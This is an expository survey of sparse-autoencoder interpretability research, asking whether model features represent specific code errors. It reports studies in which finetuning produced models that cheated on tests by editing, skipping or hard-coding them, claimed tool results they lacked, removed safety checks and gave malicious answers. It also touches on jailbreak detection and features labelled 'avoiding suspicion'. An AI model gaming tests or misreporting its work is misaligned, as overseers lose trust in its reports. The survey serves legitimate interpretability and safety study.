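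Reading only the last token is a questionable way to test for bugs, which can be anywhere in a program. Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for features when they took each feature's largest value over the whole text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 of their tasks, features beat the last-token baseline 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2% when they read features from the last token alone. They then let the ordinary probes also use the whole text, by learning which tokens to weigh most heavily, and features won 8.7% of the time.

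Although features lost on average, a single feature was sometimes nearly perfect:

| Task | AUROC of one feature | What the feature seems to respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text contain "living room"? | 0.999 | Living rooms and parlours |
| Is the place in Italy? | 0.989 | Names of researchers, according to its label |
| Is the athlete a basketball player? | 0.943 | Basketball |
| Did a person or ChatGPT write the text? | 0.82 | Full stops and other punctuation |
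| Is the sentence grammatical? | 0.76 | Ungrammatical text |

The first three tasks depend on particular words or names. The best reported feature was much weaker on grammar, which depends on how the words of a sentence fit together. Similarly, whether a variable is undefined depends on the rest of its function. One task is too little to establish a pattern, but it suggests that `NameError` could be harder for a feature to capture than "living room".

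Even the "living room" feature was narrower than its label. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 on French translations of the texts, and it did not fire on the French phrase for "living room". Features often did worse than ordinary probes across eight tasks with altered test data. Claude 3 Sonnet's broad error feature carried over from Python to C and Scheme, but a narrower error feature would also need to be tested across languages.

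A high AUROC can also come from an incidental difference between the classes. ChatGPT's texts usually ended in a full stop and human texts often ended in a space, which explains the punctuation feature. Another feature, labelled as responding to mathematical or programming notation, separated news categories with an AUROC of 0.99, which Kantamneni and colleagues attribute to differences in text length. If the buggy functions in a test set are longer than the correct ones, a feature that responds to length would appear to detect bugs.

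One result from the grammar task seems to favour features, but it is weak evidence. The grammar feature often fired on sentences labelled grammatical that were plainly wrong, such as "He will can go". A majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of a sample of 1,000 labels, and on those sentences the single feature matched the vote more often than the probes did. If the vote is right, all of those labels are wrong, so any classifier that follows the labels less closely does better on them, and a coin toss would get half of them right. Overall accuracy was about the same for all the classifiers, so the feature must have done worse than the probes on the correctly labelled sentences.

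### Detection and steering in AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering in two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, it took 500 concepts from the descriptions of existing autoencoder features. It mentions the concept "programming code contains syntactic errors", so at least one feature in these public dictionaries apparently has a label like that. The headline results are averages over all concepts, so they don't show how well the methods worked for this one.

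Autoencoder features were not competitive at detecting concepts. Among the best detectors was a direction computed by subtracting the average activation without the concept from the average activation with it. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts that contain each concept, and the supervised methods learned from 144 examples per concept. The test set included hard negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. For a concept like software bugs, a hard negative could be a text about insects.

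This simple direction was also better than features at steering. Such directions had failed for code errors in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Templeton and colleagues suspected they would work better with more data, and this result fits that suspicion.

In the steering test, a language model gave each response three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The final score was their harmonic mean, so a zero on any of them made it zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by finetuning (further training on examples). Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that this is expected because developers train these models to follow instructions. It is surely easier to get a program with a `NameError` by asking for one than by steering, but that is little evidence about whether a feature represents the error.

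Part of the gap may come from choosing the wrong features. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected and labelled features with a supervised method and came close to the AxBench score of LoRA, a lightweight form of finetuning. They call this a partial rebuttal. The result suggests that autoencoders contain better directions than their automatic labels indicate, but finding them required labelled data, which removes much of the reason for using an autoencoder on a known concept.

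According to Peng and colleagues, Google DeepMind's interpretability team responded to these two studies in 2025 by announcing that it would make autoencoder research a lower priority. Both studies used DeepMind's own Gemma Scope dictionaries.

### Interpretable features in an untrained model

Researchers often support a feature's label with an automated interpretability score, which measures how well a language model's description of the feature predicts where else the feature fires. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. In several settings, the scores were similar to those for trained transformers.

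A transformer with random weights still starts from a different list of numbers for each token, so its activation at `NameError` differs from its activation at other words. Texts are also full of patterns in which only a few things occur at a time, and an autoencoder can pick these up whether or not the model has learned anything from them. A feature that fires on `NameError` in such a model would have an accurate label and a high score even though the model has learned nothing about errors.

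Despite this result, features of trained models may still represent more than those of random transformers, because two sets of features can have the same average score while one responds mostly to words and the other to more abstract properties. A single feature of a random transformer probably wouldn't fire on both a misspelt variable and a division by zero, as the error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet does. Steering a random transformer could not produce a plausible traceback, because the model cannot write coherent text. The result therefore weakens the evidence from labels and scores much more than the evidence from controlled prompts and steering.

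A copy of the model with random weights would also be a useful control for claims about a specific error. If one of its features separated programs with a `NameError` from correct ones, that feature would have to rely on the words in the programs, because the copy has learned nothing about code.

### Features that follow a cue

Contrasting two kinds of text is the usual way to find a feature for something abstract, but the two kinds often differ in vocabulary too. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a mathematical reason why an autoencoder may prefer the vocabulary. They describe an activation during reasoning as

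$$h = a\,v + b\,g$$

Here *v* is the direction of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and *g* is everything that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next. *g* is spread evenly over *m* other directions and has an average squared length of 1. Even if the autoencoder has a perfect feature for each of these directions, the sparsity penalty reduces each feature's strength by λ/2, or to zero if the strength was less than λ/2.

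The whole cue lies along one direction, whereas each of the *m* directions gets only a typical strength of *b*/√*m*. With *a* = *b* = 1 and λ = 0.4, the cue's strength falls from 1 to 0.8, so it keeps 64% of its squared length. The varying part does worse as *m* grows:

| Number of directions *m* | Typical strength along each | Squared length that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 25 | 0.2 | 15% |
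| 100 | 0.1 | 1% |

Faults in code may have the same structure. An undefined name can arise in many ways that look different in every program, but the tracebacks all share a few words. However, the model leaves out how an autoencoder learns its features, and a real autoencoder can learn a feature for any combination that occurs often enough. Ma and colleagues offer the model as motivation for their experiments, not as a proof about trained autoencoders.

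The experiments compared texts containing worked reasoning with ordinary web text in six open models. Each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset was tested using the 100 features whose activation differed most between the two kinds of text. Inserting a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature into the ordinary text significantly increased the activation of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination, though the criterion counted even small effects.

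The researchers used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to search for counterexamples to the features that passed. It had up to ten rounds to write texts that contained no reasoning but still made the feature fire at more than half its maximum, and to reword reasoning texts so that the feature fired at less than 5% of its maximum. None of the 248 features tested this way met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning feature.

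Those criteria are strict. A feature fails if it misses some rewordings, so one that represents a particular style of reasoning, or represents reasoning imperfectly, also fails. Running the same search on features with well-established meanings, such as the one for Arabic script, would show how often good features pass. The researchers also say that their results don't rule out features that mix cues with reasoning, or reasoning spread over many features.

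The MBPP study illustrates the risk for error features, because its feature that predicted incorrect programs mostly promoted spellings of "none". Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, studied features whose directions similarly point towards variants of a single word. They switched off these features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and compared each with another feature of matched size that fired at the same position. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and method, switching off the word-like feature changed its word's score more than switching off the other feature did. A feature for "none" can therefore affect a program's output without representing a fault.

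Ma and colleagues' method would be easy to adapt to code. One could insert `None`, "Traceback" or `except NameError:` into working programs, or format harmless text like a traceback. A feature for undefined names should stay inactive. One could also rename the variables and reorder the functions in programs with a real `NameError`, and the feature should stay active. The altered examples are easier to check in code than in reasoning because running each program shows whether it has the error.

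### Do features that predict mistakes cause them?

A feature could pass all of these tests and still play no part in the model's mistakes. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) examined this with multiple-choice questions, where each answer has a score and one can measure exactly how much changing a feature shifts the model's preference. The study used eight question sets and two small Gemma 3 models. None of the questions asked the models to write or debug code.

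A classifier using up to 1,000 features at the end of the prompt predicted wrong answers moderately well, with an average AUROC of 0.72. An adapted version of HalluSAE, an existing method for detecting false statements, reached 0.775 with 100 selected features, but 100 random active features reached 0.761. Information about likely mistakes seems to be spread so widely that almost any large group of features can predict them, so good prediction is weak evidence of what the selected features represent.

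They then screened features for artifacts by measuring how strongly each one depended on the letter of the correct answer, the wording of the prompt, the order of the options, and the topic or length of the text. A feature failed if it ranked in the top 20% on any of these four measures. Of the 711 HalluSAE features, 679 (95.5%) failed, far more than the 59% of all features that this cutoff would reject if the four rankings were unrelated.

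The researchers selected 55 of the features that passed, choosing ones that predicted mistakes and whose directions were relevant to the choice between answers. They switched each one off, set it to its average, or turned it up. The shift in the table is the average absolute change in the gap between the scores of the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer.

| Features changed | Where | Trials | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Average shift |
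|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected | Question or options | 41,280 | 35 | 36 | 0.187 |
| Random | Question or options | 28,545 | 8 | 13 | 0.146 |
| Selected | End of prompt | 2,500 | 2 | 9 | 0.154 |
| Random | End of prompt | 9,950 | 18 | 22 | 0.237 |
| HalluSAE | End of prompt | 3,650 | 5 | 9 | 1.760 |

In the question and the options, the selected features corrected mistakes about three times as often as random ones, a statistically significant difference. But they also spoiled as many right answers as they corrected wrong ones, and the direction of the effect changed with the prompt's wording and the order of the answers. The HalluSAE features shifted the scores far more but did not correct significantly more mistakes. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the features reflect competition between answers in a particular context rather than a mechanism that produces errors.

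The experiment changed one feature at a time, so it can't exclude a mechanism that involves many features together. It also concerned the model's own errors, so the equivalent in code is predicting that a program the model writes will fail. A feature that recognises a fault already in the prompt may be more closely tied to what the model writes, as the error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was. Still, an AUROC above 0.7 for predicting failed programs would be no reason to expect that changing the same features would fix those programs.

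### What the reconstruction leaves out

No feature represents the part of an activation that the reconstruction misses, $e = x - \hat{x}$. In a 2024 paper, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark call it the dark matter of sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni and colleagues note that, according to Gao and colleagues' work on GPT-4, part of this error is irreducible.

Peng and colleagues think features perform worse than ordinary probes partly because the autoencoder loses some of the activation's information. It computes its features from the activation, so they can't contain information the activation lacks, and they usually contain less.

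A rare error could disappear in this way without anyone noticing. Suppose an error type makes up 10% of the variance on the tokens where it occurs, and it occurs on one token in 2 million. An autoencoder that didn't represent the error would explain only about 0.000005 percentage points less of the total variance. Adding a feature for it would therefore barely reduce the training loss or change the usual reconstruction score. A linear probe doesn't have this problem, because half of the programs in its training set can contain the error.

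A researcher could test whether an autoencoder loses information about code errors by training the same kind of probe separately on the activation, the autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and the remainder (the activation minus the reconstruction). If the probes could detect a `ZeroDivisionError` from the activation and the remainder but not from the reconstruction, the model would represent the error and the autoencoder would have missed it.

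The remainder *e* also complicates steering. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that replacing an activation with an edited reconstruction removes *e*, which mixes the effect of the edit with other damage. Adding *e* back, as Templeton and colleagues did, avoids this. But any information *e* carries about the code error then stays in place when the researcher switches a feature off. If the model still predicts a `NameError`, the feature may have represented that error, but only partly.

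### Finding errors nobody thought to look for

Nearly all of these comparisons start from a concept that somebody has already named. Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders are least useful in this setting and most useful for discovering concepts that nobody has specified, such as what makes people click on a headline or what a model represents after writing the first line of a poem. A linear probe can't be used to discover such concepts because training it requires examples labeled for a concept someone has already thought of.

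Python exceptions already have names, and labels for them are easy to get. A probe is therefore simpler than autoencoder features, and probably more accurate, for testing whether a model distinguishes `IndexError` from `KeyError`.

Many faults have no such label. The call `repeat("hello", -1)` activated the error feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, although Python runs it without raising an exception. A researcher who had trained one probe per exception would have had no reason to test it. A dictionary might also contain features for misleading variable names, for code that works only on small inputs, or for groups of faults that don't match the official exception types. Such features could show how a model itself groups mistakes.

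Kantamneni and colleagues give some support to this defence, even though their main results went against features. They first noticed the wrong grammar labels and the full stops in the ChatGPT texts by inspecting individual features, though they later found that ordinary probes revealed both problems too. A probe combines everything useful for the task into one direction, while a dictionary separates it into features that a person can inspect one by one. Many features in public dictionaries already have labels.

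Features have also done better than other methods on some known concepts, including one in programming. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) tried to stop a model from using regular expressions, a notation for text patterns, in the code it wrote. With little labelled data, switching off features worked better than the other methods they tried. Unlike most bugs, however, regular expressions are easy to recognise from their symbols.

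Features discovered with an autoencoder still need testing. A list of surprising features will include some that respond to cues rather than to the error itself, and another training run may produce a different list. The sensible order is to use the autoencoder's dictionary to suggest a kind of error, collect programs with and without that error, and then check the suggestion with new examples and a probe.

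Lamsiyah and colleagues reach a similar position in their survey. They come from the same group as the multiple-choice audit, so the two are not independent. The survey grades evidence by what it is meant to support, and its criteria translate easily to a feature labelled "IndexError":

| Claim about the feature | Weak evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The label is right | A selection of texts on which it fires | Correct predictions on new programs, including similar errors and deliberate counterexamples |
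| It predicts failures | A correlation in the training data | Success on new data, with checks for confounders and the same labels for rival methods |
| The model uses it | A change in output without proper controls | Matched prompts, controls for reconstruction error and tests of other routes to the same output |
| It can control the output | A few successful examples | Comparison with equally well-chosen baselines, and a check for side effects |

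The survey concludes that success on one of these claims doesn't establish the others. It describes a case from Makelov and colleagues in which changing an activation along one direction altered the model's answer as intended. The direction had two parts: one tracked the concept but didn't affect the output, and the other affected the output but was normally inactive. The edit therefore worked through a mechanism the model didn't otherwise use. This means a feature can be useful for controlling a model even if the explanation of what the feature does is wrong.

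## What have features shown in production models since 2024?

Companies that build commercial models can train much larger dictionaries than most outside researchers can, so narrow error features might appear in their work first. OpenAI and Anthropic have published features from such models. The code-related features are broad, and many represent the model's behavior rather than what is wrong with a program.

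### OpenAI's 16 million features for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues presented a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4 in June 2024, a few weeks after Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained it on activations from 40 billion tokens, taken at a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. Only 7% of the features were dead, compared with 65% in Sonnet's largest dictionary, partly because an extra loss term trained inactive features to reconstruct what the active ones had missed. If the relationship between word frequency and features in Sonnet also holds for GPT-4, a word that appears once in 15 million tokens would have a 50% chance of having its own feature. The dictionary should then include features for the names of common Python exceptions.

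Gao and colleagues tested how much the dictionary missed by replacing GPT-4's activations with the reconstructions. GPT-4 then predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its computing power. The same dictionary scores 98.2% on an older scale, where 0% is the damage from setting the activations to zero and 100% is no damage. The researchers prefer the comparison with computing power because zeroing does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. A model trained with a tenth of the computing power would probably be worse at finding bugs, so the dictionary may lack some of what GPT-4 represents about faulty code.

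They also checked whether the dictionary contained features they expected to find. For each of 61 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising base64 text or telling whether a person is a journalist, they looked for the single feature that best predicted the answer. The GPT-4 features improved on this test during training and predicted the answers better than single coordinates of the activation did. The same search would work for programs labelled by the exception they raise.

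All of these experiments used passages of 64 tokens, only a few lines of code. Gao and colleagues say this may be too short for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour. Passages this short would also often leave out the parameter list that shows whether a name is undefined.

Some GPT-4 features respond to concepts as technical as algebraic rings, but Gao and colleagues say that a large share of random feature activations are not yet adequately monosemantic. In its announcement, *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI says that many features fire with no clear pattern and that it has no good way to check an interpretation. It estimates that covering all the concepts in a frontier model might take billions or trillions of features.

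One feature in the announcement has the label "phrases relating to things (especially humans) being flawed". Its examples include passages about imperfect people and churches, and a comment that all software systems have "warts". The feature seems to respond to people talking about imperfection. A program with an undefined name usually contains no such remark, so this feature probably wouldn't activate on the error.

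### Insecure code and the "toxic persona"

OpenAI later used a dictionary to study models trained on faulty code. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues had found that GPT-4o became malicious in general after finetuning on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure programs, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect with insecure code and with bad advice on eight subjects, including health and car repair, and then looked for the features behind it.

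Their dictionary had 2.1 million features from GPT-4o's middle layer, with 64 active per token. They trained it on the model before its chat training and kept it fixed, so that they could compare the same features in every version. For each feature *i*, they measured how much its average strength on 44 test questions rose with finetuning:

$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

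One test question is what the model would do as ruler of the world. The researchers averaged each feature's rise over nine finetuned models, eight trained on obviously wrong advice and one on insecure code. They numbered the features by this average, so #10 had the tenth-largest rise. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features. For the 40 that produced the most malicious answers, they tuned the steering strength, allowing at most 10% incoherent answers, and kept the ten strongest. The last column shows how the same features rank by their rise on examples from the finetuning data instead of the test questions.

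| Feature | What it responds to | Rank on finetuning data |
|---|---|---|
| #10 | Toxic speech by morally questionable characters | 58 |
| #31 | Sarcasm and satire | 45 |
| #55 | Sarcasm in fiction | 47 |
| #89 | Sarcastic bad advice | 73 |
| #249 | Understatement in fiction | 322 |
| #269 | Scathing reviews | 316 |
| #274 | Conflict in fan fiction | Below 1,000 |
| #340 | Sarcastic lists of what not to do | 795 |
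| #401 | Miscellaneous fiction | 573 |
| #573 | First-person narrative | Below 1,000 |

None of the ten features concerns vulnerable code. The most effective was #10, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona. Turning it up made GPT-4o give malicious answers, and turning it down in the finetuned models suppressed such answers. The increase in its activation also distinguished every misaligned model from every aligned one in the main comparison.

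The researchers tested feature #10 on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety rules. Some jailbreaks assign the model a transgressive character. The feature's peak strength separated these from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. The second comparison is closer to telling one code exception from another.

Wang and colleagues think finetuning strengthens a character the model learned in pretraining, because that character makes the wrong answers more likely. Steering GPT-4o with feature #10, without any finetuning, lowered its loss on all the bad-advice datasets and raised it on almost all the good-advice ones. Other evidence doesn't depend on features. After OpenAI rewarded a version of its reasoning model o3-mini for insecure code, the model's written reasoning mentioned a "bad boy persona".

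The training data would therefore have been a poor guide to what #10 represents. Someone who knew only that its activation rose after training on insecure code might have labelled it "insecure code", and a monitoring tool built on that label would have flagged villainous characters instead of security flaws in code.

However, the search was unlikely to find a feature for flaws in code. Eight of the nine models learned from advice, the test questions came from an evaluation of malicious behaviour, and the final selection also rewarded malicious answers. In the ranking on finetuning data, 44 features rose more than any of the ten, and the researchers don't describe them. Some might represent insecure code. The experiment explains the broad change in behaviour, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4o has a feature for SQL injection.

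Wang and colleagues also finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable functions from PrimeVul, which people had written for real projects. This hardly raised #10, and under 1% of answers were malicious at checkpoints where the model remained coherent. One explanation is that the insecure programs in the main experiment were written as replies to a user, as if by a hostile assistant, while the programmers behind the PrimeVul functions presumably made honest mistakes. But the two datasets also differ in style and programming language. Models finetuned on human-written text could become incoherent after 5 to 10 steps, which limited how long they could be trained.

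Feature #10 could still be useful as a warning during training. Its activation rose when only 5% of the training programs were insecure, whereas malicious answers appeared only at 75%. But the activation was averaged over many questions to measure the whole model, and it can't identify which programs were insecure.

In the same paper, researchers finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheated by modifying or skipping the tests or hard-coding the expected results. The model gave no malicious answers to the 44 questions, but #10 rose somewhat. The model also more often claimed to have results from tools it couldn't use, and more often removed safety checks. The researchers searched for features behind these behaviours and found one for characters deceiving each other and another for descriptions of crimes. Both features again concern conduct, but the search prompts tested deception,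 sabotage and made-up facts, so the search could easily have missed a feature for a skipped test.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) report similar features in four open models. Finetuning strengthened features for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation. Steering a single feature made as many as 62% of answers misaligned. The researchers searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

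*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) adds a stricter test, because it extracts the persona before any finetuning and compares it with random controls of the same size. It treats the persona as a space that can have several dimensions. If a persona can span more than one direction, a type of error might too.

### Cross-layer transcoders and grouped features

Anthropic's later work also relies on groups of features. *Circuit Tracing*, from 2025, describes how a model gets from a prompt to an output. A plain autoencoder isn't enough for this, since it describes the activations at one layer but not how the model computes or uses them. The researchers replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder covers one MLP layer, but here a feature reads the activation at one layer and can contribute to the output of that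 layer and every later one:

$$\hat y_\ell = \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} D_{k\to\ell}\, f_k$$

Here $\hat y_\ell$ is the reconstructed output of MLP layer $\ell$, $f_k$ lists the strengths of the features that read layer $k$, and $D_{k\to\ell}$ holds their directions for layer $\ell$. Suppose a model detects an undefined name in layer 6, and the MLP layers keep reinforcing that signal through layer 15. Separate transcoders might need ten features to represent it, one per layer, while a cross-layer transcoder could use one.

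This freedom can also hide steps in the model's computation. A model might first detect that a name has no definition, then infer that the call will fail, and only then predict a `NameError`. A cross-layer transcoder could represent these steps with one early feature that contributes directly to the last step. The sparsity penalty can favour this because it needs fewer active features. The explanation would then match the model's output but omit the intermediate steps.

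Even with this method, the graph for one prompt contains many features with similar roles, and researchers group them by hand into supernodes. *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* describes this step as slow and automates it by giving the features' descriptions to a language model. The method was tested on questions about capital cities that require an intermediate fact. For example, naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas requires first identifying the state as Texas. The automated groups included the intermediate fact for 97 of 100 prompts.

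Grouping affects how one should judge a feature for a code error. Suppose five features each fire on 30% of undefined names and on 1% of correct programs, independently of one another. Counting the group as active when any of them fires gives:

| | One feature | Group of five |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 30% | 1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9% |
| Precision, half of programs faulty | 97% | 94% |
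| Precision, one program in 1,000 faulty | 2.9% | 1.7% |

In this example, the features together detect most undefined names, though they also raise more false alarms than they do individually. A researcher who tested them one at a time might conclude that the model barely represents undefined names.

A researcher who groups features by hand also decides what the group means. Someone who expects to find a step for undefined names might group general error features with features for misspelt words, and the result would seem to confirm the expectation. A group therefore needs a confusion table, just as a single feature does.

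### Features in system cards

Developers publish system cards that describe a new model's abilities and the safety tests they ran on it. Anthropic's (2025) card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covered reward hacking, where a model gets credit for a task without really doing it. One of the card's evaluations, Claude Code Impossible Tasks, can measure cheating from what the model does, without looking at its features. Later that year, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* included tools from mechanistic interpretability, the study of models' internal workings, for the first time.

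In 2026, Anthropic trained an autoencoder on a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude Mythos Preview, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the methods. The autoencoder's features have labels such as "unsafe/risky code patterns", "rootkit/backdoor", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". A rootkit is malicious software that hides its presence on a computer.

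The label "unsafe/risky code patterns" comes closest to describing faulty code, but it could cover anything from a missing range check to a command that deletes files. It is about as broad as the vulnerability feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. The label "rootkit/backdoor" is narrower, but it describes programs written to do harm, which may contain no bugs.

Anthropic used gradient attributions to find the features that mattered for the model's output. A common version multiplies a feature's strength by the rate at which the output changes with it:

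$$A_i = f_i\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial f_i}$$

Here *y* could be the difference in score between two possible next tokens. Gao and colleagues used the same product to find features for profanity in GPT-2 Small. The product estimates the effect of switching off each feature without a separate model run for each, but the estimate can be poor if the output doesn't change in proportion to the feature.

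If the "unsafe/risky code patterns" feature has a high attribution while a coding agent (a model that edits and runs programs by itself) is working on a file, the feature is probably influencing what the agent writes. But the agent could be adding a vulnerability, repairing one, or warning the user about one. A reviewer would still need to read the code to tell which.

System cards are also a poor source of evidence about narrow error features. Anthropic publishes them to report on safety, so a feature for avoiding suspicion is more likely to appear there than one for `KeyError`. A dictionary could contain many exception features that appear in no system card.

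### Reading activations as words

The newest methods try to avoid labelling features. Anthropic writes in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs have taught it a lot but "don't speak for themselves". Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues replaced the list of active features with ordinary text in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). One language model, the verbalizer, describes an activation in words, and another, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from that description. The researchers train the two together.

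For the misspelt `add` function, the description might say that `rihgt` doesn't match the parameter `right` and that a `NameError` will follow. This is more specific than a typical feature label, and it could describe a fault that has no feature of its own. But a description can help to reconstruct the activation and still get the exception wrong. Suppose again that the directions for `NameError` and `TypeError` have a cosine of 0.8 because they share a component *s*. If the activation contains a `NameError` of strength 1 and the reconstructor interprets every description perfectly, the squared errors are:

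| Description | What the reconstructor recovers | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A `NameError` | $d_N$ | 0 |
| An error in the code | $\sqrt{0.8}\,s$ | 0.2 |
| A `TypeError` | $d_T$ | 0.4 |
| No mention of an error | 0 | 1 |

Naming the wrong exception is still much better than not mentioning an error. If the verbalizer can't reliably distinguish the two types, naming one gives an average error of 0.4(1 − *p*), where *p* is its chance of being right, which is below 0.2 when *p* is above one half. Training can therefore reward a confident answer that is only slightly more likely to be right than a guess, so these descriptions need testing against known errors as much as feature labels do.

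Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the method by having AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model. Agents with access to the descriptions did better than the baselines and could succeed even without the model's training data. The researchers also used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. This is evidence that the descriptions help find unusual behaviour, which is a different task from telling one exception from another.

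In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues used a method called the Jacobian lens to look for concepts that a model is ready to put into words. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives showing how much each output changes with each input. The lens measures an activation's average causal effect on later outputs across many contexts, as MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains. Averaging helps separate a concept that the model can generally talk about from a direction that happens to favour a word in one prompt.

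The researchers call this set of representations the J-space. Anthropic reports that these representations are smaller in magnitude than others but affect the model's performance on tasks such as silent reasoning. When the researchers prevented Claude from using them, it still held normal conversations but lost its higher-order abilities. Fluent speech, correct grammar and recall of simple facts mostly don't involve the J-space.

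If the lens showed a word like "undefined" at `rihgt`, before any traceback, that would suggest that the model had detected the fault and could report it. The absence of such a word would be weaker evidence that the model had missed the fault. Models mostly process ordinary grammar outside the J-space, and they might process a missing bracket the same way. An autoencoder feature could still respond to the missing bracket, because autoencoders learn from the whole activation.

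### What outsiders can't check

The activations of GPT-4o and Claude are private, and so are the dictionaries trained on them. OpenAI published a website that shows texts on which GPT-4's features fire, but visitors can't run those features on new programs there, so they can't measure how many undefined names a feature misses or whether it also fires on a division by zero. Wang and colleagues released the evaluation questions, grading instructions and training data for their persona study. Others can repeat the finetuning on models they have access to, but they can't check what feature #10 responds to in GPT-4o.

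Outside review has depended on the developers' help. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) based their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, on several rounds of exchanges with Jack Lindsey, one of the J-space researchers. Anthropic was still revising its report at the time, partly in response to their questions. These exchanges were not an independent replication.

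Outsiders can test the methods on open models. Neuronpedia lists cross-layer transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, and its tools can steer single features or groups of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released natural language autoencoders for several open models, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example of the Jacobian lens on another open model. Finding or not finding a feature for `IndexError` in these models wouldn't show whether a larger commercial model has one.

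Developers could allow a direct test without releasing a model's weights. They could run the model on programs submitted by outsiders, each with one known fault or none, and publish how strongly every feature fired on each program.
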